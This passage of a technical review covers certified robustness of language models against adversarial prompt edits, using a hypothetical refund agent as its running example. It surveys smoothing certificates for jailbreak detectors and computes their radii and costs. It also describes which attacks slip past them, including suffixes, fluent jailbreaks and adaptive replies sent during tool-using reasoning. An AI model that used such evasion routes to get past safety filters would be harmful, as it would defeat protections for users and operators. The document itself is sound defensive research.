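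Doubling the temperature halves both ε and the averaged bound, but it also makes the model more likely to pick bad tokens. Suppose the right token has a logit 15 higher than each of 50,000 others. The model picks it 98.5% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 3.5% of the time at a temperature of 2. At extremely high temperatures the prompt has no influence, so edits to it don't matter, but no answer has a lead to certify. Some tasks can still be done well at moderately higher temperatures. Utpala and colleagues found that ChatGPT's paraphrases of film reviews at a temperature of 1.5 fully preserved the reviews' sentiment. In a calculation, though, one wrong digit can make everything after it wrong.

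The bounds also require the model to sample from its whole vocabulary. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens to avoid odd choices. In those systems, an edit to the prompt can raise a token's probability from zero to a positive value, and no finite factor bounds that increase.

### How far one token can move a transformer

All of this depends on proving that Δ is small for a real model. The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, a function's maximum rate of change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, explains that a single run is enough to certify such a network's answer.

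But nearly all language models are transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention mixes information from different tokens using weights that depend on those tokens, so there is no limit on how steeply the output can change. A modified attention that compares tokens by distance does have a bound, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that it depends on the length of the text. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition.

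The shop's problem is slightly easier because a customer can only replace a token with another from a finite vocabulary, so some finite Δ must exist for any given model and prompt length. However, the values of Δ that people can prove are enormous.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained models of up to 145 million parameters while limiting the Lipschitz constant throughout training. With a limit of 10, their largest model predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴. Even a limit of 10 would be far too high for the shop. In these models, the vectors that represent tokens have a size of at most 1, so swapping one token for another can move the input by up to 2 and the output by up to 20,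 whereas the worked example needed 0.001.

Newhouse and colleagues think their bounds may be loose. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was only 160, far from the worst case. The model's true sensitivity may be modest, but a certificate needs a proven bound. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a design with a finite Lipschitz constant for changes to the context and proves that such models can approximate a broad class of functions. It is not yet known how well a large model of this kind would reason.

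For transformers of the usual kind, Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token moves the output by at most

C · (ln n)^(D − 1) / n,

where n is the length of the text in tokens, D is the number of layers and C depends on the model. In a long text each token receives only a small share of the attention, which dilutes the edit. But each layer also spreads the edit to later positions, and every layer after the first adds a factor of ln n. The theorem excludes changes to the last token, which hardly matters here, since the last token is the model's own once it has started reasoning.

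The bound goes to zero for extremely long texts but is useless at practical lengths. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, the number multiplying C is about 10²³, and it keeps growing until the text reaches about 29 trillion tokens. Qiao and colleagues don't calculate C for any model. They show that some transformers come within a constant factor of the bound, so a much better bound would have to use the weights of the particular model.

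Dilution also limits what a transformer can solve. The paper proves that no single transformer can solve arithmetic problems of every length while keeping its chosen token ahead of the alternatives by a fixed margin at each step. A single token can decide the answer to an arithmetic problem, so on long enough inputs, a model whose output barely shifts when one token changes can't confidently give the right answer both before and after the change.

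### How a change passes through the reasoning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, study what happens to a disturbance as the model reasons. They treat a chain as K steps, each of which computes a new internal state from the previous state and the prompt. They assume that a difference in the previous state carries over multiplied by at most γ, and that a difference in the prompt adds at most C times its own size. If the prompt changes by an amount s, the final state then changes by at most

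[A · γ^K + C · (1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ)] · s,

where A is the largest effect on the first step per unit of change. If γ is below 1, old differences fade, but the prompt enters every step and keeps adding new ones. The bound therefore settles at C/(1 − γ) times s and never reaches zero. If the answer survives any change of up to R in the final state, even endless reasoning guarantees it only against prompt changes of up to R(1 − γ)/C.

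This theorem doesn't support Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that more steps reduce the effect of a changed prompt. Both versions of the chain start from the same blank state, so A can't be larger than C, which means the bound rises with K. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, the bound is 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, and it approaches 2.

The evidence for their conclusion is experimental. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks, using 11 to 29 differently worded prompts for each combination, and scored how much the answers varied, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). On MATH, Llama 2 scored 0.475 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.097, which is about the score Qwen3-8B would get if one of its 13 prompts produced a different answer from the rest. Chains with more steps generally had lower scores. When the researchers increased the number of steps they asked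 for from 1 to 16, the variation fell at first and then levelled off.

These results concern ordinary rewording. The prompts came from programs that search for better instructions, and nobody chose them to cause mistakes. The models also ran at a temperature of zero, so the experiments can't show whether random decoding helps.

The key assumption, that γ is below 1, is also hard to check. Wang and colleagues estimated γ by fitting their formula to the data and got values from 0.014 to 0.896. A Lipschitz constant should cover a model's worst case on any question, but the estimate for Qwen3-8B was 0.754 on MATH and 0.015 on GPQA, so the fits seem to describe typical behaviour on each benchmark. The way models write also gives reason to doubt the assumption. A tiny change in the logits can turn "now" into "not" in the model's own reasoning, and after that the two chains continue from different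 text.

Even if the assumption holds, ε can still grow with the length of the chain. Wang and colleagues bound how far apart the two versions can be at any one step, but ε adds up the effect on every token. If the difference levels off where it moves each logit by 0.001, ε is 2 for a chain of 1,000 tokens and 20 for a chain of 10,000.

The bounds are also consistent with the finding that answers vary less after longer reasoning. Extra steps give a model more chances to notice a mistake, which may explain why o1 also resisted most attacks better when it reasoned for longer. But the bounds have to allow for emails on which the extra steps build on the mistake instead, because an attacker will look for those emails.

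## How large are the certified radii, and what do they cost?

Masking certificates don't require a bound on the model's sensitivity, so researchers can compute them for real language models. Chen and colleagues did this for safety detectors, using 50 short harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. Each detector was a general language model instructed to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". For every request, they made a million noised copies, changing each token with probability 0.1. A second model repaired each copy, and the detector then judged it. They used the share of copies judged unsafe to compute a lower bound on p_A at 99% confidence, which determined the certified radius.

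The table shows the average radius for three kinds of noise. The last row counts changed characters and the others count changed tokens.

| Noise | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Randomly replaced tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Randomly replaced characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

The best average certified radius for tokens is 2.02. Much larger radii would be hard to justify for such short requests because, by the researchers' count, about three changes can remove the harmful meaning. The 99% confidence applies to each request separately, so across 50 requests the chance that at least one bound is too high could be about 40%. Correcting for this would take less than twice as many samples.

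Chen and colleagues also certified a setting closer to a suffix attack. They added 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of each request and applied noise only after the tenth token. With a noise rate of 25%, the average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. These radii apply to token replacements within the noised part, and they don't cover an appended suffix of arbitrary length.

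The ten untouched tokens make this setting easier because they may contain most of a short request. With 50% masking, the average radius rose to 12.35. With 100% masking, it was infinite because the detector received only the first ten tokens, so nothing the attacker wrote after them could affect its output.

### Why the threshold is so low

All these radii depend on the detector's threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one noised copy in 22,000. Chen and colleagues recomputed the average radius for higher thresholds, using three of the detectors and 10% masking.

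| Threshold | Average certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

With 10% masking, even a detector that flags every copy of the original request is guaranteed to flag only a 0.1 share of copies after one change, so the certified radius is zero at the last two thresholds.

A low threshold can work well for a detector because nearly all copies of a harmful request look harmful, while almost no copies of a harmless one do. The threshold can lie anywhere between these two shares, and a low one forces the attacker to reduce the share of harmful-looking copies much further. The certificate also only has to cover attempts to make a harmful prompt look harmless, since an attacker usually gains little from the reverse.

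To guarantee that one of two answers beats the other in a vote, the shop needs a threshold of one half. If it accepted any answer that more than one chain in 22,000 reached, both "yes" and "no" would often qualify.

Chen and colleagues set their threshold using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat questions. They made 100,000 noised copies of each prompt. If the detector flagged none of a prompt's copies, the true share of copies it would flag was below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence. But they chose and checked the threshold on the same prompts, so the result doesn't show how often the detector would flag harmless prompts in general.

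### How the number of samples limits the radius

If the detector flags all n copies, the lower bound on p_A is about 1 − 4.6/n. With masking, the guaranteed share after d changed tokens is then about β^d − 4.6/n. At β = 0.1, β^d shrinks tenfold with each extra token, so the number of samples has to grow tenfold.

The table gives the largest radius that a perfect result can certify at Chen and colleagues' threshold, and what the same number of samples would cost with a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens per chain. The price is $180 per million output tokens, the GPT-5.4 Pro rate that *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) uses to estimate its own costs.

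| Samples, all flagged | Largest radius | Tokens generated | Cost for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 500,000 | $90 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 5 million | $900 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 50 million | $9,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 500 million | $90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 5 billion | $900,000 |

Even at $1 per million tokens, sampling a million chains for a single prompt would cost $5,000. Chen and colleagues' detectors had to output only one word, yet the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

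The last increase, from 100,000 to a million samples, doesn't help because at five changed tokens β^d is 0.00001, which is already below the threshold. Certifying five changed tokens would also require lowering the threshold, which would take about a million copies of each harmless prompt.

Their experiments with longer prompts show this limit. Repeating the same request three times in one prompt made the key words more likely to survive the masking and raised the average radius for Llama-3-8B from 1.82 to 3.94. Five repetitions gave 3.88. At a masking rate of 25%, where the limit is seven tokens, five repetitions gave 6.84.

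On the original requests, the detectors' mistakes limited the certified radius more than the number of samples did. With 100,000 samples instead of a million, the average radius would have stayed at 1.64, and with 10,000 it would have fallen to 1.39.

### A majority vote needs fewer samples

The sample counts are huge because the threshold is low. A majority vote often needs only a few hundred samples, because β^d only has to exceed one half by a little more than 4.6/n. If the shop masks 90% of an email's tokens, 100 unanimous chains certify five changed tokens, 10,000 certify six, and no number of chains certifies seven. At the prices above, 100 chains cost between 50 cents and $90. The harder problem is getting a model to answer almost unanimously from a tenth of the text.

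If the chains disagree more often, the shop needs more of them to show that p_A is high enough. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) proves that the number of tokens needed to certify a model's reliability grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. With unanimous chains, for example, going from 99% to 99.9% confidence takes only 50% more samples. It also proves that the number of tokens grows quadratically as the gap between the two reliability levels to be told apart narrows, so halving the gap takes about four times as many.

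Seferis and colleagues found that small samples also go a long way with images. They tested the model LLaVA 1.6 on harmful requests that came with an image the attacker could alter. By their approximation, n samples give a share of the ideal average radius equal to

1 − 1.64 · z / √n,

where z is 3.29 at their confidence level of 99.9%. This gives 46% for 100 samples and 95% for 10,000. In the experiments, 100 samples gave about half the average radius of 10,000, and the share of prompts certified at a given radius was about 15% lower. On four A100 GPUs, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38.

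The approximation assumes that p_A is above 0.7 for nearly all inputs and that the radius varies continuously. In text, the radius changes by whole tokens, so collecting more samples may not increase it until the bound on p_A is high enough to certify one more token.

### Answering takes samples too

A certificate describes an average over unlimited noised copies, but a deployed system bases each answer on a limited number of them. The shop might certify only a few test emails, but it has to run the votes on every email it receives.

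The certificate can be almost meaningless in practice when the threshold is low and the detector uses few copies. Suppose Chen and colleagues' detector flags all one million copies of a harmful request during certification. In use, it flags a prompt if at least one copy looks harmful. The table shows its chance of catching the worst attack the certificate allows for.

| Tokens changed | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
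|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 2 | 63% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 3 | 9% | 63% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 4 | 1% | 9% | 61% | above 99.9% |

The certified radius is four in every column, yet a detector that uses 100 copies could miss a four-token attack 99% of the time. With 100,000 copies, the harmless prompts used for calibration could each produce four or five false hits if their share of harmful-looking copies is just below the threshold. The detector would then have to count hits instead of reacting to the first one. To keep missed attacks and false alarms both near 1% in this worst case, it would need about 600,000 copies of every prompt.

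A majority vote needs far fewer chains. In the earlier example with 90% masking and five changed tokens, the guaranteed probability of "no" was 0.58. Under the worst attack, a vote of 11 chains would return "no" 71% of the time, 101 chains 95% and 201 chains 99%. The shop needed 459 unanimous chains to establish that guarantee, so a vote that is right 99% of the time takes almost half as many chains as the certificate, and the shop has to run the vote on every email.

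In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) start from a standard procedure for image classifiers that runs the model 2,000 times per image, 50 to choose the answer and 1,950 to certify it. They replace the 1,950 certification runs with one. In a simple version of their method, the system approves an answer if the model's score on a single noised copy of the image is above a cutoff. They set the cutoff using a sample of ordinary unlabelled inputs, so that the system approves an answer changed by an attack for at most 5% of future inputs.

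On ImageNet, this reduced the total from 2,000 runs to 51, but the share of images with a certificate fell from 70% to 56%. When the system ran the full certificate on every image the shorter test rejected, the share was 72%, with an average of 829 runs. A reasoning model would need 255,000 tokens for 51 chains, or about $46 at GPT-5.4 Pro's price.

But the 5% limit, like Li and Long's bound on average error, doesn't protect each input. A customer who finds a kind of email that the low-compute test fails on could keep sending that kind.

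### Helping the model read noisy text

Raising p_A also gets more from the same number of samples. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had a language model fill in the masked words before classifying the text. They used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, to classify the sentiment of sentences and the topics of news articles. With 5% of the words changed, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than with plain masking for sentiment and 26.3% higher for topics.

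Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, extended the method to jailbreaks. When the masking rate is high, they delete the masks instead of filling them, because a model filling in that many words would have to guess too much and might change the meaning. They say the method's main limitation is running time, because filling in the words adds a model call for every copy.

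The radius depends heavily on how well the masked words are filled in. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill in the masks, the average radius of the Llama-3-8B detector rose from 1.82 to 2.76. When they used Vicuna or Llama-3 instead, it fell to zero. These smaller models often repeated their instructions or produced other irrelevant text.

Repairing the text doesn't weaken the proof, but one common shortcut in the calculation does. Let Δ be the chance that at least one changed word stays visible. Zhang and colleagues give the condition for a majority certificate as

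p_A − b · Δ > 0.5.

With b = 1, this holds for any model. They note that RanMASK, an influential method for masked text, replaces b with an estimate based on p_A, and their own procedure does the same. If p_A is 0.9 and Δ is 0.42, the left side is 0.48 with b = 1 but 0.52 with the estimate b = 0.9, so only the estimate certifies the answer.

The shortcut can be wrong. For example, suppose a model outputs "no" whenever the original word is visible and 83% of the time when it is masked. If the model outputs "yes" whenever the attacker's replacement is visible, the edit lowers the probability of "no" from 0.9 to 0.48. The certificates that failed in *CertMoE*'s tests came from RanMASK and self-denoising, so this shortcut may explain some of the failures.

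*CluCERT* (AAAI 2026) applies a related method to maths problems as well as classification. With ChatGPT-3.5, 1,000 noised copies and 95% confidence, it reports average radii of 1.16 words on GSM8K, 1.58 on the sentiment task and 3.51 on the news task, compared with 0.80, 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK. Its method also generated and processed 1,000 copies about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising.

However, several parts of the method don't fit the standard proof. It replaces each masked word with a synonym. If a customer has changed "denied" to "approved", the noised email may contain "accepted", so the noise no longer hides the edit. The bound also multiplies Δ by a stability factor between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 is an assumption about the model.

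The method then groups the noised copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. If that group has half the copies, an edit that affects 10% of all copies could shift the result within the group by 20 percentage points. The theorem about grouping assumes that grouping makes the leading answer more likely, but doesn't account for this larger shift. Without further proof, the reported radii can't count as guarantees against arbitrary word changes.

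*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026) reports much larger radii. Its method trains Llama-3-8B on partly masked prompts, so the model learns to recognise harmful requests from incomplete text. With 70% of the tokens visible, 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the reported average radius is 14.6 tokens.

This figure rests on an error. Let ρ be the probability that the masks hide every changed token. The proof correctly shows that the leading answer's margin over the runner-up must exceed

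2(1 − ρ),

but the theorem and the algorithm require only that it exceed 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by one. With 70% of the tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for one changed token, so the margin would have to exceed 1.4. No margin can be larger than 1, and the method therefore certifies nothing at this setting. The reported average is too high even for the mistaken condition, which allows at most seven tokens with 100,000 unanimous samples.

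The correct condition can certify robustness to up to six changed tokens when only 10% of the tokens are visible. But the model then answered 34.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 68.3% when 90% were visible. The training may still be useful as an empirical defence, because it cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% with 70% of the tokens visible.

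### No certificate yet for long reasoning

None of these certificates covers the answer of a model that reasons at length about an edited text prompt. The maths results for ChatGPT-3.5 come closest, but they are for an older model without extended reasoning and depend on the steps that the proof doesn't support. In October 2026, *CertMoE* still tested only classification and noted that most certification methods for text do the same.

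A small trial could be affordable. The shop could try to certify a majority answer against one changed token by masking 51% of a customer's email and running 459 chains. At 5,000 tokens each, the chains would cost about $410 per email at GPT-5.4 Pro's price, or a little over $2 at $1 per million tokens. The certificate would hold if every chain reached the same answer. A researcher could repeat the test on a few hundred emails to measure how often a current reasoning model's chains all agree with about half the words masked.

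## Which attacks on language can a certificate cover?

Even if that trial succeeded, its certificate would cover only a customer who replaces one token, not one who adds a word, rewrites the email or answers a question from the shop's agent. Most known attacks do more than replace one token. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 methods, of which 23 work on the prompt as a whole, eight on tokens and three on both.

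| What the attacker may do | What a defender can prove | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace up to d tokens without changing the length | The answer's probability stays above a threshold | Random masking or replacement before every chain |
| Replace any number of words with listed synonyms | The answer stays the same | An attacker who keeps to the list |
| Insert, delete or replace up to d words | The answer's probability stays above a threshold | Random deletion of most words |
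| Append up to d tokens | A filter still checks the original request | An attacker who leaves the original text intact |
| Move the tokens' embeddings a limited distance | The answer's probability stays above a threshold | Random noise on the embeddings |
| Corrupt a few documents out of many | The winning answer stays the same | A separate chain for each document |
| Paraphrase freely | Nothing that covers every paraphrase | A definition of "same meaning" that a program can check |
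| Attack over several turns | A bound that weakens with every turn | A worst-case probability of safety for each turn |
| Send text while the model is reasoning | A bound that depends on the total number of changed tokens | Fresh noise on every incoming text |

### Insertions and deletions

A masking certificate compares two texts position by position, so a single inserted word voids it. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit for text classifiers by using edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

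CERT-ED makes many copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with probability p, closes the gaps and classifies the shortened copies. Texts of different lengths can become identical this way. For example, "I want my money back" and "I really want my money back" can both shrink to "want money". Masking words would not allow this, because a 200-word email would still have 200 positions and a 201-word email would still have 201.

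If a customer replaces r words, the deletions remove all of them with probability p^r, and the bound is the same as for masking. Inserted words are much easier to handle. Suppose the shop receives an email with r extra words. With probability p^r, the deletions remove all of them and leave a shortened copy of the honest email. If the honest email leads to "no" with probability q, the received one leads to "no" with probability at least p^r · q. So if the received email leads to "no" at most 1% of the time, q is at most 0.01 / p^r.

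For a mix of all three kinds of edit, the certified radius is the largest whole number r for which

p^r ≥ 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2,

where p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the leading answer and p₂ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Suppose the shop deletes 90% of the words and shows that the received email leads to "yes" at least 99% of the time. By the formulas in CERT-ED, it gets these radii:

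| Edits the customer may have made | Certified radius in words |
|---|---|
| Any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements | 6 |
| Replacements only | 6 |
| Deletions only | 6 |
| Insertions only | 37 |

A customer who can only add words therefore could not have turned a majority "no" into this "yes" with 37 extra words, wherever they put them. As usual, an honest customer gets the certificate only if the model outputs "yes" almost every time when given only a tenth of the email.

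Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a small language model they trained to classify shortened texts. They used 4,000 copies per certificate and 95% confidence.

| Task | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
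| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

At a deletion rate of 90%, no text can have a radius above six, so at least half of the spam and LUN texts reached the maximum. Film reviews of about the same length had a median radius of two. The researchers point out that the sentiment of a review may depend on a single adjective, while signs of fake news are usually spread over the whole text.

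Longer texts tolerate more deletion, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the method, sets the deletion rate by length. An attacker who adds a word therefore changes the rate slightly, and the proof has to allow for this. AdaptDel increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In CERT-ED's results for long texts, each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly ten million, so this increase corresponds to only about four more word edits.

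A reasoning model in RoBERTa's place would have to reason from the one word in five, ten or twenty that remains.

### One typo, several tokens

A radius also depends on what counts as one change. Most tokenizers keep common words whole but split unusual strings into pieces. "Refund" may be one token, while "refumd" may become "ref", "um" and "d". Changing one letter then replaces one token and inserts two more, which moves every later token two places. If the typo is near the start of a 200-token email, nearly 200 tokens may differ in a position-by-position comparison. Chen and colleagues note that even an extra space can change the tokens considerably.

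A certificate for two replaced tokens therefore may not cover a single typo. The shop can avoid the problem by applying the noise to words or characters before the tokenizer runs. CERT-ED separates words at spaces, so "refumd" counts as one replaced word however the model splits it. A typo that adds a space, such as "re fund", still counts as two edits.

Character edits can also be certified without sampling. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much a classifier's output can change per edited character, so a radius can be computed from a single run of the model. On the news-topic task, the method verified correct answers for 38.8% of texts against one character edit and 13.9% against two. It works for convolutional classifiers, which have a simpler design than the transformers behind reasoning models.

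### Suffixes and embeddings

Erase-and-check needs few checks against an attacker who only appends text, but many more if the attacker can add text in several places. Kumar and colleagues show that the number of checks grows like (nd)^k for k inserted blocks of up to d tokens each in a prompt of n tokens. For a 200-token email, allowing two blocks of up to 20 tokens instead of one would raise the number of checks from thousands to millions.

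*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) treats an added suffix as a set of token replacements. Its method, DCRS, pads the prompt to a fixed length with dummy tokens. A 200-token email might get 20 dummy tokens at the end. If a customer appends 20 tokens, they replace the dummies and the length stays at 220. A word inserted at the start of the email would still shift every later token, and a suffix longer than the padding is outside the threat model.

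If the certificate only counted replaced tokens, a 20-token suffix would count as 20 replacements, and a majority certificate would require masking about 97% of the text. DCRS therefore measures both how many tokens an attack changes and how far it moves their embeddings. It shows the model a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings.

A simple bound, cruder than the best possible one, shows why the second measure helps. If the subset leaves out every changed token, the attack has no effect. If not, the model still has to distinguish two sets of embeddings through the noise. When the changes move the embeddings by a total distance s and the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability of "no" falls by at most

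(1 − β^d) · (2Φ(s/2σ) − 1),

where β is again the chance that a token stays hidden and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. With p_A = 0.99, β = 0.9, five changed tokens and s = σ, the guarantee is 0.83. Masking alone gives 0.58.

The gain depends on the attacker making only small moves in embedding space, but a customer can type any word, and the shop can't enforce a limit on embedding distance. If the noise were strong enough to hide any replacement, the model couldn't tell the words apart. A short distance also doesn't guarantee a similar meaning, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings.

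### Text and images together

Customers often attach a photo to their email, which gives an attacker a second input to change. Separate certificates for the email and the photo don't guarantee robustness against someone who changes both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate for this case.

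The proof uses the same worst model as before, which gives the desired answer on the noised inputs that favour the original over the attacked version. With two inputs, the likelihood ratios multiply, so a noised email and a noised photo that each slightly favour the attacked version can together be strong evidence for it. The worst model's answer therefore depends on both inputs jointly and can't be described by two separate thresholds. The Gaussian noise on the image simplifies the calculation because it makes the combined ratio vary continuously, so a single cutoff gives the exact minimum.

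With masks on the text, their formula reduces to

β^d · Φ(Φ⁻¹((p_A − 1 + β^d)/β^d) − ε/σ),

where ε is the total size of the change to the image and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Suppose the shop masks 90% of the email, adds noise to the photo and finds that p_A is at least 0.99.

| Attack | Guaranteed probability of "no" |
|---|---|
| Five tokens replaced | 0.58 |
| Photo changed by 1.5σ | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.43 |

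"No" keeps its majority against either attack but not against the two together.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on memes whose text and picture are harmless alone but hateful together. They used a safety filter based on a vision-language model, 10,000 samples per meme and the low threshold of about one in 22,000 that Chen and colleagues chose. With appended text, the joint certificate covered 3.07 tokens on average, and a text-only certificate covered 3.26. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere, the averages fell to 0.33 for the joint certificate and 1.02 for the text-only one. The researchers explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

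The suffix averages come from 100 memes for which at least one method certified something, so they overstate the typical result. With three appended tokens and an image change of size 0.5, the filter's answer was both correct and certified for 38% of memes. Computing the full range of joint certificates took about 500 seconds per meme.

### When a small edit changes the right answer

The number of edits between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "My kettle arrived broken, please refund me" and "The pot was damaged on delivery and I'd like my money back" make nearly the same claim but share almost no words. A single edit can also change the right answer. An order of 17 cups and 12 plates has 29 items, but changing 17 to 71 makes the total 83.

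A certificate with a radius of one on the original question would prove that the model still outputs 29 after this change, when 29 is no longer correct. A model that adds correctly has a true radius of zero, so any valid certificate with a larger radius proves that the model gets a neighbouring question wrong. This is another reason to doubt that *CluCERT*'s average radius of 1.16 words on grade-school maths problems covers arbitrary word changes. If it did, the model would often have to give its old answer after a number in the question changed.

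Chen and colleagues turn this observation into an upper limit that they call the Human Bound. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information someone would have to remove before a request stops being harmful. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, K is 2. An attacker who replaces those K tokens with neutral ones gets a harmless request at distance K. A judge who understands the text must change its verdict there, so the radius within which the verdict should stay the same is at most

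K − 1.

Adding one word, such as "never", may reverse the meaning of a sentence even if the rest stays the same. A detector can have a certified radius larger than one word, but only by continuing to flag requests that are no longer harmful.

The researchers estimated K for each request, and the average bound was 2.12 tokens, barely above their best average radius of 2.02. For short requests, a better proof could therefore barely increase the radius, as long as the radius counts replaced tokens.

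Their other limit, the Bayesian Bound, concerns the noise. If the defender masks each token with probability β, the masks cover all K important tokens with probability β^K. A detector that needs those tokens can't flag the request in that case, so

p_A ≤ 1 − β^K.

Putting this into the masking certificate from earlier gives a guarantee of at most

(1 − β^K) − (1 − β^d) = β^d − β^K

after d changed tokens. More masking hides the attack better, which raises the first term, but it also hides the meaning more often, which raises the second. The table shows the best compromise for one changed token.

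| Tokens that carry the meaning (K) | Best masking rate | Highest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

If K is below 5, no masking rate can certify a majority against even one changed token. In general, K must be at least about 4.4 times d. This explains why detectors with a very low threshold can certify short requests but a majority vote can't. The limit applies to a "yes" that depends on a few words about a broken lid, but not to a "no" that the model gives by default.

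In their experiments with repeated requests, Chen and colleagues also compared both bounds with the certificate for random replacement at a noise rate of 25%.

| Times the request appears | Human Bound | Bayesian Bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 |

The gap between the two bounds grows from 0.02 to 6.64 tokens. An attacker has to alter every copy of the request, so the Human Bound rises by about three with each repetition, but the Bayesian Bound does not increase as much. The researchers attribute this to noise being more likely to remove needed information from a longer request. By their formula, however, repetition makes K larger and the loss of all the important tokens less likely. The detector's threshold holds the bound back instead, by limiting it to about seven tokens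 at this noise rate.

They suggest making the noise depend on the text, which could leave important words visible more often. The proof would then have to cover an attacker who influences which words the system treats as important, a problem they leave open.

### Synonyms and paraphrases

A list of permitted synonyms is a partial answer, because it describes changes that are supposed to preserve meaning. If each of 30 words has five listed synonyms, an attacker may change all 30 at once, which allows about 10²³ versions of the text. The shop could get a guarantee without noise by sorting words into groups that don't overlap and replacing each word with a fixed member of its group. Every permitted version would then reach the model as the same text.

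But a customer may use words that aren't on the list. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow any replacement word, which means their certificate covers far fewer changed words. A list also covers only word-for-word substitutions, and whether two words are interchangeable depends on the sentence. "Inexpensive" can replace "cheap" when the customer means the price, but not when they are complaining about quality.

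A defender can try to cover free paraphrase by certifying a region of embedding space. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes how researchers collect reworded versions of a sentence, compute their embeddings and draw a region around them. A verifier can then check that a classifier gives the same label everywhere in the region. This covers a paraphrase only if its embedding falls inside. A sentence with a different meaning may also fall inside, and the certificate can then again guarantee a wrong label.

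Fluent jailbreaks also fall outside all the edit limits. When Pratap and colleagues tested such prompts against erase-and-check, the attacks succeeded at the same rate no matter how many tokens the defence erased, because the prompts contained no inserted text to find.

### Text that arrives during reasoning

Prompt noise works because the attacker has to finish writing before the defender draws the noise. A reasoning model with tools keeps reading new text after it starts reasoning. It may search the web, open a page or ask the customer a question, and an attacker who sees these actions can adapt to them.

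Suppose the refund agent reads a masked email, asks one of ten follow-up questions at random, and then reads the reply without masks. Each question has its own trick word, which produces a "yes" for that question only. If the shop tests a reply written in advance with one trick word, the reply fools 10% of chains. But a customer who sees the question before replying can fool every chain. The certificate for the email still holds if the replies don't depend on the agent's questions and the shop treats them as fixed, but here the attacker chooses new text after the chain begins.

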